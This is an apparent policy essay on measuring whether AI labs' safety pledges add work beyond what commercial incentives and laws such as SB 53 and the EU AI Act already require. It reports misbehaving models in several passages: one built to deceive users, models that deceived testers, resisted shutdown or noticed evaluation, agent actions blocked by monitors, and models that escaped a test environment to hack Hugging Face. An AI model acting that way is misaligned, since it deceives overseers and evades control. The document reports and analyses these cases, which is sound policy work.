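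Anthropic's recent delay of a training run has the same problem. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date. The company had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the blogger believed that Anthropic had moved something. But outsiders have only the company's word for how long the delay was.

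A third view is that assessors should base their count on things an outsider can check. They could use a positive list, a fixed set of activities treated as additional without a case-by-case test. They could apply a discount, counting dual-benefit work at a set fraction of its size. Or they could ignore spending and look at results or at whether the company took particular precautions. Nobody seems to have worked out a list or a discount for AI safety pledges, so the versions described here are inferences.

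### Lists and discounts

A positive list names kinds of work that someone has judged companies would do little of without a pledge. An auditor only has to check whether a project is of a listed kind. A list might include tests of whether a model behaves well only when it detects an evaluation, and leave out content filters for consumer products. A developer that spent 10 units of compute on the tests and 100 on the filters would get credit for 10. That credit may be wrong for a particular company, which might have run the tests anyway or built better filters because of its pledge, but the auditor doesn't have to work out what the company would have done without the pledge.

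Giving no credit for dual-benefit work is harsh, because companies would not have done all of it without a pledge. A discount gives partial credit:

credited effort = listed work + rate × dual-benefit work

At a 30% rate, 100 units of dual-benefit work earn 30 units of credit. With the 10 units of tests, the developer's total would be 40. It could earn the same credit with 40 units of listed work and no filters, so the discount also gives it a reason to prefer the listed work.

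A discount would only slow down a company that wanted to fulfill a research pledge with content moderation. In the earlier example, a developer that owed 20 units could fulfill its pledge with one year of checking outputs. If that work counted at 30%, the year would earn 6 units, and the developer would need a little over three years at the same level. To prevent this, assessors would have to leave moderation off the list or limit how much of a pledge it can fulfill.

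The rate is correct for a group of companies if it equals the share of their dual-benefit work that the pledges caused. Suppose two companies each do 100 units of such work, and pledges caused 60 units of the first company's work and none of the second's. A 30% rate gives each company 30 units of credit, so the total of 60 is right but the credit for each company is wrong. The second company can pledge without doing any extra work, so it may be more willing to pledge. If it alone pledges, it gets 30 units of credit and the public gets no extra benefit. A rate that is accurate for the whole industry can therefore be too generous to the companies that volunteer.

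### Two proposals for classifying compute

People who want to slow AI development have come closest to working out a set of rules. They call this slowing pacing, which means delaying when companies develop AI systems of a given capability. One method is to limit the compute that companies use to make models more capable, which requires defining what the limit covers.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) wanted a definition with three properties. Cutting the compute spent on the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially. The cut should still do so if companies change or redescribe their work to escape the label. And the definition should be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it improves capabilities.

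They noted that counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would satisfy all three. They preferred a narrower definition because it would let companies use their remaining compute for safety and keep giving outsiders access to models. If auditors found the narrower definition too hard to apply, its exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development could be removed.

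Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, described how a company could account for its use of compute. It would log every job on its chips, recording the hours used and, for research, who ran the job and with what code and data. It would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand, into capabilities and other work. Work that helps both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities. The company would publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

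The plan's second part is to move compute away from capabilities. Larsen and Dean's repost of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) shows how a company's compute might be divided before and after this change, using illustrative rather than measured shares.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
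| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Both proposals classify activities without estimating what companies would have done anyway. Dean and Larsen's plan doesn't count serving customers as capabilities work, although companies have the strongest business reason to do it. That suits their aim of slowing AI progress. They roughly estimated that a 15% cap on capabilities from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year.

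The published shares would still help someone judging a safety pledge, because they list safeguards separately from research. Suppose all the research in the fourth row is about safety, which is generous, since some of it could be product development. A total-effort count for the "before" column is 4% + 4% = 8% of compute. A positive list of only the research would give 4%, and a list combined with a 30% rate for safeguards would give 4% + 1.2% = 5.2%. For the "after" column, the three figures are 22%, 11% and 14.3%. Anyone could do these calculations without knowing what the company had planned.

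### Which principles carry over to pledges

Westover and Sheffield would rather label harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up AI progress. The equivalent for a safety pledge is to err toward counting too little as safety. When assessors count too much, a company gets credit without changing anything, and the legislators and customers who rely on its pledge may never notice. A company that gets too little credit has a reason to complain and can produce its records.

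The preference for fixed rules has a bigger drawback for pledges than for pacing, however. Work on a method that makes models both safer and more useful would earn no credit under Dean and Larsen's treatment of mixed projects. That would again encourage companies to keep safety work separate from their products. Counting such work at a discount would reduce the problem, but assessors would then have to decide which projects qualify.

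Any rule also has to hold up if developers relabel other work as safety work. Anthropic has said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. Anthropic's estimate of its safety compute also depends on how it labelled its own work.

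Dean and Larsen pointed out that companies can mislabel projects without planning to deceive anyone. A team that gets more compute when it describes a project as safety research will tend to find reasons to describe it that way. They propose that a company publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it classed as non-capabilities, choosing them at random with odds that depend on how much compute each project used. They also want companies to make these reports where false statements carry penalties, eventually in their financial disclosures.

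Even so, an audit of this kind may be too coarse for a safety pledge. Dean and Larsen argued that their basic method wasn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, and that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% when companies have strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, it is more than the 4% that went to non-capabilities research in the "before" column. An auditor could then confirm that the capabilities share had fallen from 66% to 20%, but not whether a company had kept a promise to spend 4% on safety research.

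The publication rule proposed by the AI Futures Project avoids part of this problem, because auditors mainly have to check that the research is public. The group chose a low starting share so that the result would be tolerable even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. If rivals will read the research, a company might keep its best code out of the experiments, which could make them less relevant to its real systems. Researchers could therefore ask auditors for permission to withhold details.

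Publication may also be a rough sign that work is additional, because competitors get the results for free, although AI Futures Project didn't make this argument. A company may still publish for commercial reasons, such as attracting job applicants.

Simple rules also suit a pledge of money or staff, with one exception. Westover and Sheffield treated activities that use very little compute as negligible, which makes sense for a limit on compute. A pledge needs a different rule here, because a small team that reviews whether a model is ready for release could matter a great deal and use almost no compute.

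### Results and duties instead of inputs

A company could spend everything it promised on safety and still release a dangerous model. AI Futures Project's preferred long-term system would therefore limit risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company's operations over a coming period. The government would require the weighted average of these estimates to stay below a threshold. As an example, the group gave a 1% chance per month of human extinction or permanent loss of human control, which it called enormously high, comparing it with the US limit for aircraft of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours.

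A risk limit rewards precautions that a rule based on safety research's share of compute doesn't. If a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, withdrawing the model lowers the risk but adds nothing to the safety research budget. The same is true of choosing a design that is less efficient but easier to monitor. The assessors also wouldn't need to know whether the company took these steps out of concern or for business reasons.

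But AI Futures Project warned that risk estimates are subjective and that companies would press assessors to lower them. It also thought that a limit on near-term risk might not encourage enough long-run safety research. This is a serious drawback when judging a pledge of long-term research like OpenAI's, because under a results-based rule companies could get the least credit for the research they have the least commercial reason to fund.

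Measuring results doesn't remove the counterfactual question either. If a developer promises to halve the success rate of jailbreaks and does so, the promise added nothing if corporate customers would have insisted on the same improvement, as they might have. Some measures of results also describe capability more than safety. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking its base models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to help pace AI development. Falling perplexity would show that models were improving, but not that they were becoming safer.

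Another option is to require particular precautions by law, so that legislators don't have to decide how much credit a company deserves for promising them. Amodei has asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, according to Tech Trenches. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also by thezvi, reports that he regards his legislative proposals as a minimum. The Institute for Progress wants policymakers to first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks.

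Even a waiting period requires good records of compute, because a company could break the rule on chips that nobody monitors. For this reason, Lifland (2026) argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on AI research requires audited reports of compute use. If the law exempts safety research from the waiting period, auditors also have to decide what counts as safety research, as they would under a spending pledge.

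### When a list or a rate is wrong

A positive list becomes less accurate when safety research becomes profitable. Suppose a list includes a method for finding hidden faults in models, and a developer spends 40 units a year on it because of a pledge. Two years later, customers start to demand the method, so the developer would now spend the 40 units even without the pledge. It still gets credit for all 40 each year until someone changes the list.

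Revising the list often would shorten that period but make the list less useful to companies, because a developer is less likely to start a five-year research project if the work might stop counting after one year. A compromise would be to review the list every year but apply removals only to new pledges, although some old pledges would then receive undeserved credit.

A deeper problem with the discount is that its rate is itself a guess about the average counterfactual. If pledges caused only 10% of dual-benefit work, a 30% rate would give three times as much credit as it should. If they caused 50%, it would give 40% too little. A positive list involves the same kind of guess, since it in effect applies a rate of 100% to everything on the list and 0% to everything else. Fixed rules therefore still depend on guessing the counterfactual, but they replace a separate guess about each company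 with one guess about a whole kind of work.

The best defense of a fixed rate is that it is a published guess, which other people can challenge. If a company says privately that it would have spent 50 units without its pledge, critics can do little to check that. If the rule is that 30% of safeguard work counts, critics can point to developers that made no pledge and run similar safeguards, and argue for 10%. A company also can't raise its credit by understating its plans, because the rate doesn't depend on them.

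This reply is convincing only if someone other than the companies sets the rate and critics have data to challenge it. AI Futures Project described a competing version of its proposal that would provide some of that data. Auditors would estimate how much a company gained from any capability insights in its safety research, and regulators would adjust the required share accordingly. Assessors could similarly revise a discount using spending records from before and after pledges, or baselines that estimate what each company would have spent anyway. Until such evidence exists, a low rate is safer.

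## Which safety work has a business reason behind it

To draw up a positive list or set a discount, assessors need to know which kinds of safety work companies already have a business reason to do. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) studied this in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* to help governments and philanthropists avoid funding research that AI companies would do anyway.

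### What companies published up to 2024

The study covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. Delaney and colleagues searched the companies' websites and a server where researchers post papers before peer review. They kept papers on "safe AI development", meaning the development of AI systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. This definition excluded work on systems already in use. They found 80 papers and put each into whichever of eleven categories fitted best.

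Four categories contained 69 of the 80 papers. The largest was research on better ways of using human judgments to train models. The second largest was mechanistic interpretability, which examines a model's internal numbers to try to work out what it believes and how it reasons. The other two were robustness research, which aims to keep a model's behavior acceptable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs, and safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies.

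The paper then considers how research in each category might benefit the company, whether by improving its reputation with customers and job applicants, helping it comply with regulation, or making its products more useful. The table gives the paper's main points for the five categories with the strongest or clearest assessments.

| Area | Papers | Main business reason | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
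| Human feedback | 31 (39%) | Makes models much more helpful | Some methods need years of research before they pay off |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | Attracts skilled staff and may help in designing better models | Most customers don't see it, and progress could bring stricter rules sooner |
| Robustness | 10 (13%) | Lets companies sell AI for high-stakes uses | Can reduce a model's best performance |
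| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Help satisfy regulators and support claims that a model is safe | A failed test can damage the company's reputation |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 (4%) | Reduces liability for serious accidents | May make AI systems less useful |

Companies can have a business reason to do safety research without having one to do it well. Delaney and colleagues warned that companies might design evaluations that look rigorous but are easy to pass. Counting staff hours or compute would not show whether an evaluation was easy or hard to pass.

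The study left out the values of a company's leaders and employees because their effect on the choice between research areas was unclear. It suggests that values may have mattered for interpretability, where it credits Anthropic with 12 of 17 papers (although its total for the category was 19). This concentration might reflect Anthropic's history more than any incentive shared by all three companies. Leaving out values is a serious omission for estimating a baseline, which should also include work that a company would do out of conviction.

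Delaney and colleagues expected three areas to stay neglected. In each they had found few papers or none, and they didn't expect companies' incentives to grow much:

- Model organisms of misalignment are simple AI systems that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise badly behaved, so that they can test safety methods on them (1 paper).
- Multi-agent safety deals with risks that arise when AI systems interact with each other (no papers).
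- Safety by design tries to build systems that are safe from the start, for example with a formal proof of how they will behave (2 papers).

These would be natural candidates for a positive list. But the authors described their predictions as tentative, and an area can stop being neglected.

### Whether the neglected areas stayed neglected

Nobody appears to have repeated this count for papers from 2025 and 2026, so the evidence on how the forecast turned out is only partial. Most of it is about why companies did the research rather than how much they did.

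Anthropic began work on model organisms before the forecast. In July 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described a team there building a version of the company's AI model, Claude, that would deceive its users. The model would have a public goal, such as answering helpfully, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The researchers wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception. Customers had no obvious use for a deceptive chatbot, so Anthropic more likely pursued the project out of conviction than to increase sales, although it may also have helped the company recruit researchers.

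By 2026 companies had stronger business reasons to study bad behavior in models. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that AI models had hacked companies and deceived people during testing. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst, told the newspaper that the more immediate issue was how "model misbehavior" would affect AI companies' ability to scale. Anthropic warned investors in its draft prospectus that its models might resist being shut down or conceal information. It also said that a model might know it was being tested, which it called a "significant limitation" on judging the model's safety, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

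Model organisms are one way to study such behavior before it causes an incident. So even without a count of later papers, the forecast that incentives would not grow much looks doubtful for this area.

Running many AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, has created a similar need. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A monitor checked every action before an agent took it. That month it analyzed more than 1 billion decisions and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed what agents had already done, partly to catch behavior that developed gradually across several of them. It flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people.

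The second system deals with part of the multi-agent problem, but most of this monitoring fits better in another of the study's categories, controlling untrusted AIs. That category covers ways to make a model less dangerous even if it is inclined to act against its developer's intentions. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on control either, but they left it off their list of areas likely to remain neglected. They were probably right, because a company that lets thousands of agents work on its own systems needs to stop them from doing damage, whether or not it has made a safety pledge.

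Safety by design has no comparable source of demand. A formal proof might eventually help sell AI for running power stations or surgical robots, but a company that wants to release a chatbot next month can't wait for one. Safety by design seems the most likely of the three areas to have stayed neglected.

If company research in one of these areas has grown, when and at which companies it grew could help explain why. Growth that began before any incident, mainly at a company whose leaders had long worried about the problem, would suggest that their convictions were the cause. A sudden increase after an incident at the company would suggest that the incident was the cause. If every company that used large numbers of agents, including those without pledges, began similar work, commercial need would be the best explanation. But incidents and commercial need are hard to separate, because an incident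 can frighten customers and investors into demanding the research.

### What corporate research leaves out

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work, including research on AI products in everyday use, and adds Meta, Microsoft and six American universities to the three companies in the earlier study. It identifies 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classes 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, a classification made with help from OpenAI's o3-mini model. Companies contributed to 383 of the safety papers and universities to 795. For much of the analysis, Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a company with two of four authors got credit for half a paper.

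"Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only academics were still studying ethics and bias. Just 4% of corporate papers covered high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and false answers. The paper argued that companies' research priorities increasingly followed business incentives, and that companies had reasons to play down problems with their own products.

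The comparison with universities makes that explanation less convincing. Universities have no chatbot sales to protect, but only 6% of their papers dealt with these subjects. Strauss and colleagues suggested another reason, that outside researchers can't see the records of how people use AI products. Universities might publish little on these subjects because they lack data, while companies might do so out of commercial caution, but the percentages alone aren't enough to confirm either explanation.

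Business incentives should also encourage companies to work on some of these subjects. A bank won't keep paying for a model that invents figures, nor will a software company keep paying for one that writes faulty code. Companies may well do much of this work without publishing it, since a product team has little reason to write a paper about a fix, and a published list of faults could help someone suing the company. Strauss and colleagues noted that companies were keeping more of their research internal.

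If much of the commercially required safety work is never published as papers, an assessor who estimated a baseline from paper counts would set it too low.

Counting published papers can also overstate the share of a company's research that goes to safety. In the data from Strauss and colleagues, safety and reliability made up 15% to 18% of the companies' papers, depending on whether the reported total for generative AI includes the safety papers. But a commenter on the LessWrong post *how much of ai labs research is safety* pointed out that companies publish little of their work on making language models more capable. The commenter thought published papers couldn't answer the question in the post's title, because the important figure was safety's share of work on the most advanced language models.

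### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest case of safety research becoming a product method. People rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model so that it gives more answers of the kind they rated highly. Researchers first developed RLHF to make AI systems safer, and Delaney and colleagues traced it to a 2017 paper. It also made chatbots much more useful. A language model without such training tends to continue the user's text, whereas one trained on feedback is better at inferring what the user wants and providing it.

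A company selling a chatbot today would pay for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) even if it cared nothing about safety. The training also makes the chatbot less likely to give offensive answers or advice on committing crimes, which protects the company's reputation. So if a developer counted all of its RLHF spending toward a safety pledge, most of that money would be what it had to spend to make its product anyway.

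It doesn't follow that funding the method in 2017 would have added nothing. Suppose a pledge had paid for RLHF research that year, and that companies would otherwise have developed the method for their products in 2020. The pledge would have brought it forward by three years. It should get credit for the safety benefits of those three years, but not for every chatbot that companies have trained this way since. (The dates are invented, and nobody knows when commercial demand alone would have produced the method.)

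The category of human feedback also includes research that is much further from practical use. In debate, for example, two AI systems criticise each other's arguments while a person judges them, which could help people supervise systems that know more than they do. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods that were ready to use, because the rewards would be sooner and more certain.

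The "human feedback" category also includes a 2023 experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, the problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on. The category with the strongest business case therefore contains some of the research most likely to depend on a pledge. A fixed discount for everything called "human feedback" would give too much credit to routine chatbot training and too little to longer-term research. A positive list would have to name specific methods, and someone would have to check whether each was already in use in products.

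A company with business reasons to use RLHF may still leave some of the method's safety problems unsolved. Chatbots often tell users what they want to hear, a fault known as sycophancy. A company that trains its model to please people may be slow to correct this, since users may enjoy the agreement. Strauss and colleagues listed sycophancy among the side effects that alignment research was overlooking. A pledge to find and correct it could therefore lead to work that would not have happened otherwise, even though the company would have paid for RLHF anyway.

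### Defending against jailbreaks

Jailbreak defense, unlike RLHF, has had a clear business purpose from the start. Unpredictable behavior can damage a brand, and Delaney and colleagues gave the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which called itself Sydney and threatened users soon after its launch. They thought robustness research was especially likely to go unpublished because it could help attackers, so its share of published papers probably understates how much work goes into it.

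Anthropic's prospectus gives several business reasons for safety work. According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026), harmful use of its models could lose the company customers and revenue and make it liable for damages, and insurers might not be able to cover a catastrophe. Anthropic also warned that some abilities might be discovered only after release, and that it might have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense", in a passage quoted by The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Avoiding that expense is a reason to test a model thoroughly before selling it.

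The defences are costly too. A developer pays for the compute that checks requests and answers, which has reached 16% of total compute in some OpenAI launches. Strict filters also turn away some honest customers, such as a biologist with a legitimate question. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported that Anthropic uses what it calls trusted access programs alongside its guardrails. At first, the company allowed only selected organisations to use Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) gave that restriction as an example of safety commitments shaping what the company sells.

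A company would therefore have some jailbreak defences without a pledge, but it might choose weaker ones. Suppose making a filter stricter would cost a company $50 million a year in compute and lost sales. It would also prevent $20 million a year in expected damage to the company's business and $500 million in expected harm to the public. A company that cared only about profit would leave the filter as it was, because the change would cost it a net $30 million a year. If a pledge led it to make the change, only the added strictness would be additional.

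An assessor would find it difficult to tell from a company's accounts how much it spent on a basic filter and how much on making that filter stricter. Both settings run on the same chips, and the engineers who maintain the filter also decide how strict to make it. The best evidence would be a record showing that managers had considered a weaker setting and knew what the stricter one would cost.

The business case is also weaker where the developer's name isn't on the product. If a travel agency builds a chatbot on a developer's model and it gives dangerous advice, many customers will blame the agency. Strauss and colleagues noted that products other companies build on a model may lack many of the safeguards in the developer's own chatbot, and they found little or no published research on how widely or how well these companies use safeguards. They also criticised Clio, an Anthropic tool for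 studying how people use Claude, for covering users of the company's app but not businesses that connected to the model directly. A pledge to protect users of other companies' products might therefore add more than a pledge to protect users of the developer's own chatbot, although this is an inference from the incentives and nobody seems to have measured the difference.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

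Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, includes figures on how the company divides its compute. Safety received about 6% of research compute in the week from 13 to 20 July, according to the company's estimate. Within the part of that research driven by AI, the safety share was about 12%.

News outlets reported the second figure differently. Mint and The Indian Express gave it as the share of AI-driven research compute that went to safety. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that AI-driven work made up 12% of all research compute, which is not a claim about safety. Bloomberg reporter Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring".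 That could suggest a share of the company's total compute, and monitoring is only one kind of safety work.

The two correct figures are compatible. Suppose Anthropic used 100 units of compute for research that week, 25 of them on AI-driven work. Safety would have received 6 of the 100 units (6%), including 3 of the 25 (12%). The other 3 safety units would have been 4% of the remaining 75. AI-driven work couldn't have used much more than half of the research compute, because 12% of a larger share would have exceeded safety's 6% of the total.

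The 6% also depends on how Anthropic classified research that served safety and capability equally. If it counted that research as capability work, as Dean and Larsen would, then 6% understates the total safety effort. If such research used another 10% of the compute, the total would be 16%. Counting mixed research as safety work could make the safety share very large. Anthropic argues that it has to make AI more powerful in order to make it safer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*, so even training a more capable model might count as safety work.

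Anthropic's draft filing for investors didn't disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express, whose article drew on Reuters' review of the document. The draft did warn that returns on safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competed with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. Anthropic wouldn't need to give that warning about work that paid for itself, so the statement suggests that at least some of its safety research has a weak business case.

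Anthropic filed the public version of its IPO filing, known as an S-1, on 26 October 2026. The breakdown in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) has separate lines for serving customers, research and marketing, but none for safety. It is unclear whether the filing gives a safety figure elsewhere. The company doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers.

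The breakdown allows a rough estimate of Anthropic's spending on safety compute. Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, the total would be about $356 million for the six months. The 6% comes from a single week after that period and may not apply to all internal use, so the real amount could be quite different. The estimate also leaves out salaries.

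Compute can be a poor guide to how much safety research gets done. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration, published by Anthropic in April 2026, in which nine AI agents ran a safety research project. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. They closed 97% of a performance gap on their task, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a week. If such projects become common, a developer could do much more safety research while barely changing the share of its compute that goes to safety.

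None of these figures shows how much of the work would have happened anyway. Anthropic presented the 6% as a way to track the pace of AI development and didn't estimate what the share would have been without its public safety commitments. It did write that it would expect its measurements to shift if companies coordinated to slow development, which suggests that its use of compute depends partly on what its rivals do. It also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, but their checks alone wouldn't supply the missing estimate.

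Anthropic's own explanations are hard to use as evidence because it has reasons to describe its motives differently to different audiences. Customers and legislators may want to hear that it makes sacrifices for safety, while investors may worry about the expense. After reading the S-1 closely, thezvi thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

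In a public exchange with the critic Nathan Calvin, Amodei listed choices that he saw as evidence of Anthropic's commitment, including strictly filtering biological content and delaying the release of its Mythos model. He acknowledged that people could suggest ulterior motives for each one. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agreed that the choices had been expensive, but thought that other legitimate considerations had compelled the company to make several of them. Even a large sacrifice may have been the company's best option, so its size doesn't prove that a pledge caused it.

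## What law and liability already compel

The law requires some safety work, whether or not a developer has pledged to do it or has a business reason to. A developer's legal floor is the work it must do to comply with laws already in force. That work can't count toward a voluntary pledge, so an old pledge adds less when a new law raises the floor.

Suppose a developer would use 12 units of compute a year on testing for its own reasons, and it pledges to use 20. The pledge adds 8 units. If a new law then requires 15 units, the pledge adds only 5, even though the developer still uses the 20 it promised. A law that required only 10 units would not change what the pledge adds, because the developer would use 12 anyway.

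A strict counterfactual test would credit a pledge that led a company to obey a law it would otherwise have broken. The company most willing to break the law could then earn the most credit for obeying it. Assessors can avoid this by excluding legally required work, whether or not they think the company would have complied without the pledge.

### What each law requires

The main laws for frontier developers are the EU's AI Act and statutes in three American states. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), all three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

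| Law | Status in December 2026 | Safety work required | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable by the European Commission since August 2026 | Testing the most capable models, reducing serious risks, security, incident reports | Where to set risk tiers, and whether to sign the Code of Practice |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework that the company must follow, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days | Risk thresholds, precautions and budget |
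| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Registration from January 2027, framework and audits from January 2028 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | The framework's contents and the choice of auditor |

According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, the EU's strictest rules apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can add other models case by case. The AI Act also allows far larger fines, up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. California can fine a developer up to $1 million, and New York and Illinois up to $3 million for repeat violations. If complying with a state law cost $50 million, a company that cared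 only about the fine would save money by paying it instead.

Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following its Code of Practice, which is voluntary to sign. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, quotes a measure in the Code that requires signatories to define measurable tiers of model capability for each major risk, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. A company has to test its model to know which tier it has reached, so the measure compels some evaluation work, but the company sets the boundaries between tiers. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way, so a signature alone isn't evidence of extra work.

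California's law leaves even more to the developer. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what precautions it takes and how it prevents theft of the model. But the law sets no minimum for any of these and doesn't require a particular amount of staff, money or compute. As with the Seoul commitments, a company with an undemanding framework could apparently comply at little cost.

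SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it wrote, so a company with a more demanding framework has to do more by law. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had committed to, including some on loss of control, and so may have broken the law. If the group is right, SB 53 had made that commitment a legal duty.

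This creates an exception to the rule that required work can't count. If a developer pledges to run an expensive test and writes it into its framework, the law then requires the test, but only because the company included it, so the pledge should still get the credit. An assessor should therefore set the floor at what the law would have required without the pledge. The company can also loosen that requirement later, because SB 53 lets it weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

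California's SB 53 requires the developers it covers to have a framework, but the legislature acknowledged in the law that the major companies were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. According to METR, the first appeared in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments, so at least one company didn't need that pledge to write one. Twenty companies agreed at or after Seoul to publish a framework, and twelve had done so by December 2025. The Seoul pledge may deserve some credit for frameworks that appeared before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Since then, covered developers can't attribute having a framework to a promise, because the law requires one.

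Later laws with similar duties add much less to what developers must already do. Latham & Watkins advised that developers already prepared for the California and New York laws would need no "significant new outlay of resources for more than a year" to comply with the Illinois law. The Illinois audit will add a substantial new requirement in 2028. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, must see unredacted documents, and has to report on the developer's compliance and internal controls. But the auditor will largely check the developer against a framework that the developer wrote, so one with weak standards could still pass.

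Congress could also reduce what the law requires of developers. As of late November 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting stronger state laws stand. If Congress removed a state duty, a company's promise to keep doing that work would again go beyond what the law requires.

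### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duty, so work under it could be additional, unlike compliance with SB 53.

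Little suggests so far that the accord has changed what companies do. A spokesperson for OpenAI told the news agency AP that the company was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors. Google pointed to its existing testing, and Meta to recently updated standards and changes in how its board works. The companies may have planned all of this before they signed. The accord is only 308 words long, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told AP that companies' commitments under President Biden had included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which this accord lacks.

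The audits are the part of the accord most likely to add to what the law already compels, because no American state will require them until 2028. Even then, the accord's audits may go further than the law. Illinois mainly requires an auditor to check whether a company complies with state law, while the accord's auditor is supposed to find out whether the company's controls work.

### Lawsuits, insurers and customers

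The legal minimum also includes older laws that apply to every business. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an offline test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. SB 53 didn't cover the attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This appears to be because of how the statute defines reportable incidents. Most involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The statute also covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

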